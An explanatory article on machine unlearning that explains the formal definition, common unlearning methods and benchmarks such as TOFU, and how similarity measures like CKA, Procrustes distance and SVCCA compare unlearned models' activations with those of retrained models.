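# Representational similarity between unlearned models and models never trained on the forgotten data

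## What does it mean for a model to be as if it had never seen the data?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on some of its data. The first motive was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting the stored records is not enough once a model has trained on them, because an attacker can recover information about the records from the model itself (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020, *Amnesiac Machine Learning*). Developers have since taken up unlearning for other purposes, such as removing copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

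The sure way to remove the unwanted data's influence is to discard the model and train a new one without that data. This costs too much for large models, so researchers look for cheaper ways to adjust the existing model. It is hard to tell whether the adjusted model is equivalent to a retrained one, but one way to check is to compare the numbers the two models compute internally when they process the same input.

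### Three models and a definition

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the data to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The original model is trained on all the data. An unlearning method modifies the original model to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, with the original training procedure, and is the standard for judging whether unlearning succeeded.

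The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. According to *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), their definition required that deleting an example give the same outputs as if the example had never been there. Later authors relaxed "the same" to "similar", borrowing from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one record can affect a result. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version that most work now builds on, from Neel and colleagues (2021).

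Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and D∖F for the retain set. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning method. A(D) is then the original model, A(D∖F) a retrained model and U(A(D), F, D) an unlearned one. The method U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set F and every collection M of possible models, both of these hold:

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ M] + δ

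Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ M] + δ

In other words, unlearning must produce any given kind of model about as often as retraining does. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce identical distributions of models. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10% more likely under one procedure than under the other. The δ term loosens this limit slightly for rare outcomes.

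The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples change from run to run, so two retrained models already differ from each other, and an unlearned model need not match any particular one of them. Matching weights also would not show that two models were trained on the same data. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Thudi and colleagues that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights.

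Unlearning in this sense also does not mean getting the forget set wrong. Suppose the forget set is a single photograph of a cat and the retain set holds thousands of others. A retrained model will very likely still recognise the cat, and so should the unlearned one. What has to go is only the additional knowledge that came from training on that photograph. (Removing the whole concept of a cat is a different task, for which Triantafillou and colleagues want a separate name.)

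### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, which many papers call representations.

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, passes a picture x through a series of layers. The penultimate layer produces a list of 512 numbers, the activation h(x). The output layer, or head, multiplies h(x) by a matrix W, which has one row for each class, to get one score per class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its output depends on the picture only through W·h(x).

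Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token position. Every layer updates each vector using information from earlier positions. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers per position, so a ten-token sentence yields 160 activation vectors, while the classifier's penultimate layer gives one. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. The choice of position therefore matters when testing whether a model still holds a fact. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) looks at the positions just before each token of the answer, where the model predicts that token.

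### Methods of unlearning

A handful of methods recur in the experiments on activations. Three of them come from work on image classifiers.

Graves and colleagues proposed two procedures. One gives the forget-set examples random wrong labels and briefly trains the model on them. The other takes the recorded updates from every training step that involved the forget set and subtracts them from the weights. Graves and colleagues used the name "amnesiac unlearning" only for the subtraction, but Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use "amnesiac" for the relabelling. Their own method, SSD, finds the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set, compared with the training data as a whole, and shrinks them without further training. SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original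 model to match the original's output probabilities on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set.

For language models, the simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's prediction error, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it on the forget set. The error has no upper limit, and the procedure soon ruins the model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that performance on other material dropped to zero and the answers turned to gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the probability the original model gave it, and the push weakens as the gap grows. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model. They did so because NPO can keep pushing down answers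 that the original model had barely memorised and do too little to those it had memorised well.

Another approach is to train the model to answer "I don't know", or something like it, to questions about the forget set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) instead steers the model's activations for forget-set text towards a random target at one chosen intermediate layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets out the training objective, which has a second part that keeps the retain-set activations close to those of the original model.

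None of these methods uses a retrained model, since having one would make unlearning unnecessary. They push the model being unlearned away from the original model, or towards wrong labels, refusals or random vectors. If its activations end up matching those of a retrained model, that is a side effect.

### The usual tests, and TOFU

Checking the formal definition directly would require many models. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes as infeasible for language models. Most researchers instead test the outputs of a few models.

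Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the unlearned model gets right, and retain accuracy is the same figure for the retain set. The target for each is the retrained model's score. If the forget set is an entire class of images, the retrained model never learned that label and scores zero. If it is a random sample, the retrained model may get most of it right, so a score of zero would be a failure. Such a score could also compromise privacy, because, as Kurmanji and colleagues warn, unusually poor performance on an example can reveal that someone removed it.

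A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in the training data. Foster and colleagues explain that it relies on models tending to do better on data they trained on than on new data. After successful unlearning, the attack should do about as well on the forget set as it would against a model retrained without that data.

For language models, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, as the de facto testbed. To build it, Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, by training them further on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 before fine-tuning, and 0.98 afterwards,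 for how much of the correct wording its answers contained.

The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the result can be compared with a proper standard, the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues call this the retain model.

Maini and colleagues score an unlearned model by its "forget quality". For each question about a removed author, they divide the average probability the model gives to five false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. They then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of these ratios with the distribution in the retain model. A high p-value means the test detects no significant difference between the two. For a Llama model fine-tuned on all the authors, the p-value against the retain model was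 about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four methods they first tried reached the usual threshold of 0.05 when removing 1 per cent of the data, and on the larger forget sets the models that scored well had become useless for anything else.

Although this test also measures only outputs, it is more demanding than accuracy because it can detect a model that no longer gives the right answer but still ranks it above the wrong ones.

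### Why matching outputs do not settle the matter

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned classifier's activations can differ from the retrained model's even when the two models' output scores match exactly on every training example.

The proof rests on a simple property of the output layer. A matrix with more columns than rows always sends some nonzero vectors to zero. Take one of these and call it z₀, so that W·z₀ = 0. Now imagine an unlearned model whose penultimate activations equal those of the retrained model on the retain set, and equal those of the retrained model plus z₀ on the forget set. For any forget-set example x, its output is

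W·(h(x) + z₀) = W·h(x) + W·z₀ = W·h(x),

which is the retrained model's output. The outputs agree on all the training data, while every forget-set activation is off by z₀.

For example, if the activation has two entries and the output matrix is W = [1 −1], the output is the first entry minus the second. The vector z₀ = (5, 5) gives an output of 5 − 5 = 0.

| Example | Retrained activation | Unlearned activation | Output of both |
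|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set example 1 | (3, 1) | (8, 6) | 2 |
| Forget-set example 2 | (0, 2) | (5, 7) | −2 |
| Retain-set example | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 3 |

The shift can be any size, even z₀ = (500, 500), without changing the outputs. But anyone who can read the activations can easily detect it. With the original shift, adding the two entries instead of subtracting them gives 4 for the first forget-set example in the retrained model and 14 in the unlearned one, and the sum is also 10 higher for every other forget-set example. Yong and colleagues prove that some weighted sum of the activations always exposes such a shift. The network would also have to distinguish forget-set inputs from all others in order to shift only those, which is odd for a model that is supposed to be as if it had never seen them.

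In an image classifier with 512 activations in the penultimate layer and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions in that layer have no effect on the scores. The argument does not carry over directly to the last layer of a language model, where the output matrix has far more rows than columns (about 128,000 rows, one per token, and 2,048 columns in Llama-3.2-1B) and may send no nonzero vector to zero. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score for comparing activations, ignores any shift that all the inputs share, so it would rate these two models as identical if computed on the forget set alone.

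Yong and colleagues rightly call their theorem modest. It proves that a mismatch can exist even when a model's outputs are perfect, but not that any real method leaves one. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) provide experimental evidence of that in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*. To remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they froze every layer except the last. They then trained the last layer to reproduce the original model's scores for the other nine classes while ruling out the tenth.

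The procedure took 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times faster than the five established methods Jeon and colleagues ran for comparison. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, and accuracy on new pictures held up. The unlearned model was closer to a retrained model than any of the five on membership inference, and second closest on a direct comparison of output probabilities. By the usual tests this was among the best unlearning available, although every activation before the last layer was still identical to the original model's. When Jeon and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions, a retrained model's activations for pictures of the removed class lay scattered among the clusters of the other classes. In the quickly unlearned model they were exactly where they had been in the original, and anyone with access to the weights could replace the last layer with a new one trained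 on those activations.

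## How is the similarity of two models' activations measured?

An entry's position in a network's list of activations has no fixed meaning, so for most pairs of networks, similarity can't be measured by running the same input through both and subtracting one list from the other, entry by entry. For example, swapping two of the 512 entries in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18, along with the two matching columns of the output matrix, leaves every score the same but changes those two entries for almost every picture. Because training begins from random weights, two networks trained on the same data will generally carry the same information in different entries, or spread it over several.

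More generally, multiplying the activations h(x) by any invertible matrix A and the output matrix W by A⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged, since (W·A⁻¹)·(A·h(x)) = W·h(x). A similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences between activations, and the measures in use differ in which ones they ignore.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity measure should stay the same when activations are rotated, reflected or rescaled as a whole, but not when they are multiplied by just any invertible matrix. They prove that a measure which stays the same under every invertible matrix gives the same result for practically any activations once a layer has at least as many entries as there are inputs. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, while a layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries. With one activation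 vector per question, some invertible matrix turns almost any 40 vectors into almost any other 40, so such a measure would rate practically any two models as identical.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that the directions along which activations vary most are similar in networks with different starting weights. A measure that ignored the relative amount of variation along each direction would discard that information.

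### Linear CKA, step by step

Centered kernel alignment avoids matching entries altogether. It compares how the two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

1. Run the same n inputs through both models and record the activations at the chosen layer. Call the results X and Y, with one row per input and one column per entry, or feature. X and Y may have different numbers of columns.
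2. Centre each feature by subtracting its average over the n inputs.
3. For each model, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. A table entry is large and positive if the two inputs lie in the same direction from the average, and negative if they lie on opposite sides of it.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table:

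CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. It is never negative, because the numerator also equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which pairs every feature of one model with every feature of the other. A score of 0 means no feature of one model is correlated with any feature of the other.

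This version is called linear CKA because it scores pairs of inputs with a dot product. CKA can also use other scoring rules (kernels), such as one that gives more weight to close neighbours, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with that kernel and the linear one in most of their experiments.

### A worked example

In a simple example, three models each represent the same four inputs with two features. The second model's activations are the first model's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. The third model's are the first model's, tripled along the first axis.

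| Input | First model | Rotated and doubled | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Every column already averages to zero, so centring changes nothing. In the first model, each input has a dot product of 1 with itself, −1 with its opposite and 0 with the other two. The table K therefore has eight nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, and its size is √8.

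In the rotated model, the same eight entries are 4 or −4. The products of matching entries add up to 8 × 4 = 32, and the sizes multiply to √8 × √128 = 32, so CKA is 32 / 32 = 1.

In the stretched model, the four entries for inputs 1 and 2 grow to 9 or −9, and the four for inputs 3 and 4 stay at 1 or −1. The products add up to 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40. The product of the sizes is √8 × √328, or about 51.2, so CKA is 40/51.2, or about 0.78.

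A later layer could undo this stretch by dividing the first feature by three, so the stretched activations hold the same information as the originals. In this small example the score cannot fall below about 0.71 however far the axis stretches, but with more features it can fall much further. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of activations that are related by an invertible linear map but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), where M can be arbitrarily large. The CKA is about 0.2 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. A low CKA therefore shows that two models arrange the inputs differently, but not that one of them lacks information the other has.

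### Shifts that centring removes

Centring also means that adding the same constant vector to all the activations does not change CKA. This matters for unlearning because researchers usually compute CKA separately on the forget set and the retain set, so a shift shared by every example in one set does not affect that set's score. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, chose CKA because retraining is random and CKA does not depend on rotation or overall scale. Their Representation Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of the CKA scores on the forget set (a) and the retain set (b), 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low.

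In the model Yong and colleagues constructed for their proof, every forget-set activation is shifted by the same vector z₀. Centring subtracts the mean activation, which also removes z₀, so forget-set CKA is exactly 1. The retain-set activations already match, so retain-set CKA is also 1, as is the combined score.

The shift affects CKA if the forget and retain inputs are pooled in one calculation. Suppose that in the retrained model, four forget inputs and four retain inputs both occupy the four points of the example above. In the unlearned model, the forget inputs move 4 units to the right and the retain inputs stay put. Centring all eight inputs together removes only the average shift of 2 units, which leaves the forget inputs 2 units to the right and the retain inputs 2 units to the left. The pooled CKA is about 0.16.

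It can be hard to tell from a paper whether the researchers centred the data. Le and colleagues and Yong and colleagues give the formula without the centring step, which Kornblith and colleagues treat as preparation done before applying the formula. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) write the step out in full in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a study of language models. Skipping centring would change the results, because a large offset common to all inputs dominates every dot product and pushes the score towards 1.

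### Large directions and outliers

CKA scores depend largely on the directions in which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting the formula in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions of variation ordered from most variance to least. Each match between a component of one model and a component of the other counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

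If activations vary along two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, deleting the smaller direction entirely still leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the old and new activations. CKA can therefore be almost 1 even if the deleted direction was the one that distinguished the forget set.

CKA can also be insensitive to low-variance components in real networks. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, describe earlier work by Ding and colleagues (2021), who tested statistically whether similarity scores follow changes in how well a network functions. Removing the low-variance components of the activations hardly affected CKA, even where it significantly lowered the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen activations. An unlearned model could therefore keep a small amount of information about the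 forget set, enough for a probe to detect, and still have a CKA score close to 1 against a retrained model.

Davari and colleagues prove that CKA can also fail in the opposite way, by falling sharply when little of importance has changed. Take a set of centred activations, leave a subset S where it is, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the old and the new activations approaches

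ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √d

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, m is the average activation for those inputs, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activations. The number d is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and equals the number of features if the variation is the same in every direction.

The limit can be calculated for an idealised ten-class image classifier. Le and colleagues build on the finding that fully trained classifiers tend to place their classes at equal distances from one another, with the pictures of each class bunched together. Ten such classes of equal size use nine directions, so d = 9. If one class moves far away while the other nine stay put, the formula gives a CKA of 1/3 for all ten classes together. If only one picture out of 10,000 moves, the limit is about 0.0003.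 The picture would have to move very far to approach that limit, but at 100 times the typical length of an activation, CKA has already fallen to about 0.3.

Like the shift z₀, such a move may leave the network's outputs unchanged. Davari and colleagues also show that one can choose the direction so that the same boundary still separates the two groups with the same margin. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment, and CKA again falls as the shift grows, although the classes stay separable.

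A similarity score pooled over many inputs can be low because the activations for only a few of them have shifted. This is a defect for most purposes, but it is partly an advantage in unlearning, because a shift that affects only the forget set is a trace of that set, whether or not the output layer uses it. The score can be equally low whether the whole forget set has shifted or just one unusual input has, so a researcher has to look at the activations to find out which.

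### Too few inputs

CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and many features. The bias comes from the diagonals of the tables K and L, where each entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is positive in any model. In this case the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest, so the two tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common.

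*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated sets of random numbers. If both sets have p features and n inputs, the formula simplifies to p/(p + n + 1). The table shows its values for sizes typical of unlearning experiments.

| Inputs | Features | CKA of unrelated random data |
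|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 512 | 0.09 |
| 400 (TOFU, 10 per cent) | 2,048 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.98 |
| 40 (TOFU, 1 per cent) | 2,048 | 0.98 |

These figures overstate the problem for real activations, which vary mostly along a small number of directions and so behave as if they had fewer features. Still, a forget-set CKA of 0.9 is much weaker evidence of similarity for a language model tested on 40 questions than for an image classifier tested on 5,000 pictures. Counting every token of an answer as a separate input raises n, but neighbouring tokens have related activations, so they add less information than the same number of independent inputs would.

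Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, corrects this by replacing the sums in the formula with unbiased estimates. The version in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) sets the diagonals of both tables to zero and works on small batches of inputs, so it doesn't need to hold the activations for a whole dataset in memory. Debiased CKA is close to zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. When Murphy and colleagues compared a fixed random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with others of up to 250,000 features, ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

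Murphy and colleagues also recommend checking the score by shuffling one system's inputs, so that its response to one picture is paired with the other system's response to a different picture, and computing the score again. When they did this with image classifiers and recordings of human brain activity, ordinary CKA hardly changed, which means that most of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the pictures. Debiased CKA dropped to zero. The same check would work for an unlearned and a retrained model.

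To reduce small-sample bias, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used debiased CKA in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, which compared vision-language models before and after unlearning with only 100 inputs in each of four categories. Where data are plentiful, the simplest solution is to use more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images.

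### Measures that depend on shared coordinates

Unlearning usually changes the original model only modestly, so the entries of the unlearned model's activations still correspond, at least roughly, to those of the original's, and the two can be compared directly. Two groups of measures rely on this correspondence.

For each layer, Xu and colleagues find the first principal component of the activations, the direction of greatest variation, in both the original and the updated model. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a value of −1, which would suggest that the direction has reversed, may mean nothing. PCA similarity is also unstable when the two largest components have nearly the same variance. In the first model of the four-point example, their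 variances are exactly equal, so any direction could count as the first component.

PCA shift measures movement instead of direction. Xu and colleagues average the activations of each model, project both averages onto the original model's first two components, and record how far the average has moved along each. Mean PCA distance summarises the result in one number:

PCA distance = average over layers of √((change along component 1)² + (change along component 2)²)

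Unlike CKA, this distance detects a shift common to all the inputs. But it has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the activations, so distances measured in different models are not comparable. It also misses any movement outside the two chosen directions.

Yong and colleagues compare the direction of movement with that of retraining. Write Δᵤ for the average change in activations, over a set of inputs, from the original model to the unlearned one, and Δᵣ for the average change from the original to a retrained model. Their measure is the cosine

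cos(Δᵤ, Δᵣ) = Δᵤ·Δᵣ / (‖Δᵤ‖ ‖Δᵣ‖)

A value of 1 means unlearning moved the average activation in the same direction as retraining did, though not necessarily as far. Because the calculation keeps the averages, the shift z₀ in Yong and colleagues' construction would usually change this measure, although it does not change forget-set CKA.

The cosine assumes that the entries of the activation vectors correspond across the original, unlearned and retrained models. In Yong and colleagues' main experiment, the classifiers started from weights pretrained on another image dataset, CIFAR-100, which probably kept the entries aligned. Networks that start from separate random weights have no such alignment. A positive cosine can also overstate the similarity, because both changes are measured from the same original model. For example, if the three models' average activations are equally long and all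 perpendicular to one another, the cosine is 0.5 even though the unlearned and retrained models have nothing in common.

Yong and colleagues also split each activation into a part along Δᵣ, the direction in which retraining moves the activations, and a part perpendicular to it, and compute CKA for each. The part along Δᵣ is a single number per input, so its CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. Comparing the two CKA values shows whether the remaining mismatch lies mainly along Δᵣ.

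### Procrustes distance and SVCCA

Like CKA, two other measures do not need the entries to correspond. Procrustes distance scales two centred sets of activations to the same total size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared differences that remain. The result runs from 0, a perfect fit, to 2. In the four-point example, it is 0 for the rotated model and about 0.21 for the stretched one.

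Procrustes distance gives more weight to small directions than CKA does. In the earlier example, where a direction with a standard deviation of 1 disappears and one with a standard deviation of 10 remains, the Procrustes distance is about 0.01. As a share of its full range, that is about 100 times the drop in CKA. The square root of the distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so by that measure two models are never farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third. CKA does not satisfy this inequality, as Davari and colleagues note. A high CKA between the unlearned and original models, and another between the original and a retrained model, therefore do not reliably show how similar the unlearned and retrained models are.

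SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) predates the use of CKA on neural networks. It first reduces each model's activations to the principal components that account for a set share of the variance, often 99 per cent. It then finds the weighted sum of one model's components that correlates best with a weighted sum of the other's, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is usually the average of these correlations. As long as the first step keeps the same components, applying an invertible linear map to the activations does not change the score, so SVCCA gives the stretched model in the four-point example a score of 1, where CKA gives 0.78.

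The table shows whether each measure's score stays the same when a change is applied to every input of one model. "No" means the score can change.

| Measure | Same after a rotation? | Same after stretching one axis? | Same after a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes, if the same components remain | Yes |
| PCA similarity | No | No | Yes |
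| PCA shift and distance | No | No | No |
| Cosine between mean shifts | No | No | No |

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. They then tested whether several similarity measures could match each layer of one network to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. SVCCA found it 9.9 or 15.1 per cent of the time, depending on whether the score averaged the correlations or their squares. The difference largely disappeared with transformers, where all the measures matched layers reasonably well, so the case against SVCCA is much stronger for image classifiers than for language models.

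Switching from CKA to SVCCA would not remove the difficulty with small forget sets, because SVCCA's correlations are biased upwards as the number of features approaches the number of inputs. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) notes this bias and uses CKA instead for batches of 64.

The choice between CKA and SVCCA can affect how successful unlearning appears. Yong and colleagues mainly use CKA, but they also computed SVCCA for their ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Under both measures, the methods' scores were close together in the earlier layers and further apart at the penultimate layer. In the last two layers, however, a retrained model set aside as a benchmark scored lower under SVCCA than under CKA, which made the unlearned models look closer to retraining.

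Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because it preserves more of the similarity between independently retrained models. If a measure gives two valid retrained models a low score, a low score for an unlearned model is weak evidence about whether it has forgotten. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test supports this choice, and the evidence is independent because the test did not involve unlearning. But the size of the gap between unlearned and retrained models depends partly on the measure. Yong and colleagues made the SVCCA comparison with a single retrained model, so it does not show whether the unlearned models would fall within the normal range of retrained models under SVCCA.

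## Which model should stand for never having seen the data?

A similarity score also depends on the reference model, which researchers compare with the unlearned model. Five kinds are in use or available. They are trained on different data, so the same score means something different with each.

| Reference model | What it was trained on | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Everything, including the forget set | Unlearning changed little |
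| Retrained model | The retain set, from scratch | The unlearned model resembles one that never saw these examples |
| Retain model | General text, then the retain set | It resembles one that missed these examples in fine-tuning |
| Base model | General text only | It resembles one that had no fine-tuning at all |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | General text without a whole topic | It resembles one that never studied the topic |

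### The original model

The original model is the easiest reference to obtain, because anyone who runs an unlearning method already has it. Balaji and colleagues compared models only with their own earlier versions, and one of their results shows that this comparison can reveal little. They made LLaVA, which accepts both text and pictures, unlearn harmful text. The success rate of attacks using harmful pictures fell from 86 per cent to 1 per cent, but the CKA between the model's activations for the pictures before and after unlearning was still 0.95.

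The model's behaviour had changed almost completely, but its activations had hardly changed. Balaji and colleagues suggest that text and pictures share a decision boundary near LLaVA's output, so unlearning could move the boundary without changing the layers before it. That may be right, but judging whether a similarity of 0.95 to the original model is too high requires a model that never saw harmful material. That model's similarity to the original might also be 0.95, or it might be 0.6.

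A low CKA score against the original model is just as ambiguous, because adding enough random noise to the weights would also lower it without selectively removing what the model learned from the forgotten data. Comparison with the original measures how much the model has changed, but not whether it has become more like a model that never saw that data.

The original model is more useful as a second reference. *AI Engram* (2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with both the original and a retrained model, and treats high similarity to the retrained model and low similarity to the original as the ideal. Low similarity to the original is not necessarily ideal, however, because the original and retrained models share most of their training data and may be quite similar to each other. If their CKA is 0.8, an unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would also score 0.8 against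 the original, and a score of 0.3 would be a sign of damage.

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the similarity between all three pairs of models: original and retrained, unlearned and original, and unlearned and retrained. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, all three pairs were highly similar in the early layers. In those layers, a high similarity to the retrained model doesn't show that unlearning worked, because the original model is also highly similar to it.

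The similarity score between the original model and a retrained one is a natural baseline for judging progress. Two separately retrained models also score below 1 against each other, and their score is the most one can expect an unlearned model to reach. Suppose the first score is 0.80 and the second is 0.95. An unlearned model that scores 0.83 against a retrained one has covered only a fifth of the distance from 0.80 to 0.95, even though 0.83 sounds high.

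### Untraining and unlearning

The formal definition of unlearning uses the retrained model as the reference, and retraining is usually feasible for image classifiers. But the retrained model may still contain a good deal of information about the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that it is therefore the right reference for only one of the two tasks called unlearning.

They call the first task untraining. It removes the influence of particular examples, such as the records of a person who has asked for their data to be erased. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only some examples. Removing knowledge about biological weapons would be unlearning, because no one can list every sentence in the training data that contributed to that knowledge.

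Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure, as before. Let F* be all the examples in D that express the concept, so that F is part of F*. The two tasks have different targets:

- untraining should produce a model like A(D∖F), trained on everything except the forget set
- unlearning, in the narrower sense, should produce a model like A(D∖F*), trained without any example of the concept.

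Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of simple shapes. The original model classifies every shape correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and a star, and the remaining data contain several more circles but few other stars. A model retrained without the forget set still gets the two circles right, because it has learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. If the aim was to remove the concept "circle or star", the reference is a model trained with no circles or stars. Triantafillou and colleagues assume this model would get all of them wrong.

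The same unlearned model could therefore pass one test and fail the other. A model that still recognises circles behaves as it should after untraining but has not unlearned the concept, while one that fails on every circle has lost more than untraining should remove. The two reference models should also differ in their activations. In a model retrained without the forget set, the two circles probably still lie close to the other circles, but a model that never saw a circle was never trained to group them together.

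How much a retrained model knows about an example depends on how far the original had memorised it. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score introduced by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman in 2020:

memorisation of x = Pr[model trained on D is right about x] − Pr[model trained on D without x is right about x]

If a picture of a cat is mislabelled as a chair, a model trained on it may well reproduce the wrong label, but a model not trained on it will almost never do so, so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary picture of a cat, both models may give the correct label with a probability of about 0.98, so the score is close to 0.

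If the original model had not memorised any of the examples in the forget set, and those examples had little effect on its predictions for other examples, untraining requires no change to the model. The original is then already about as good as a retrained one, and an unlearning method could score well against the retrained model by doing nothing. The comparison is therefore informative only if the forget set noticeably influenced the original. Removing the concept behind the same examples could still require a large change.

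The two targets coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept, as when researchers remove an entire class from an image dataset. Jeon and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, and the retrained model scattered the removed pictures among the other classes. If the forget set were instead a random sample from all ten classes, the retrained model would still learn every class, and one would expect the forgotten pictures to fall into their usual clusters. The target activations therefore differ greatly between the two kinds of forget set, even if both experiments use a retrained model as the reference.

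The distinction between untraining and unlearning also explains some failures. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues (2024) in which methods for removing the effects of corrupted training data failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. The methods were designed for cases where all the corrupted examples are known, so they were suited to untraining, but the task was to unlearn the corruption.

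The reference for removing a concept is much harder to build. A few examples do not determine which concept they stand for. Two circles and a star, for instance, could represent "circle or star" or "shapes without right angles". Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that F* may be impossible to specify in practice, and that some abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, may come from so many different examples that no sensible F* exists. With large language models, researchers often do not know whether the forget set was in the training data.

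### What TOFU's retain model can guess

TOFU avoids most of these problems by using fictitious authors. The forget set contains every question about a removed author, so the retain model has never been trained on the facts about that author, and the two targets coincide for those facts.

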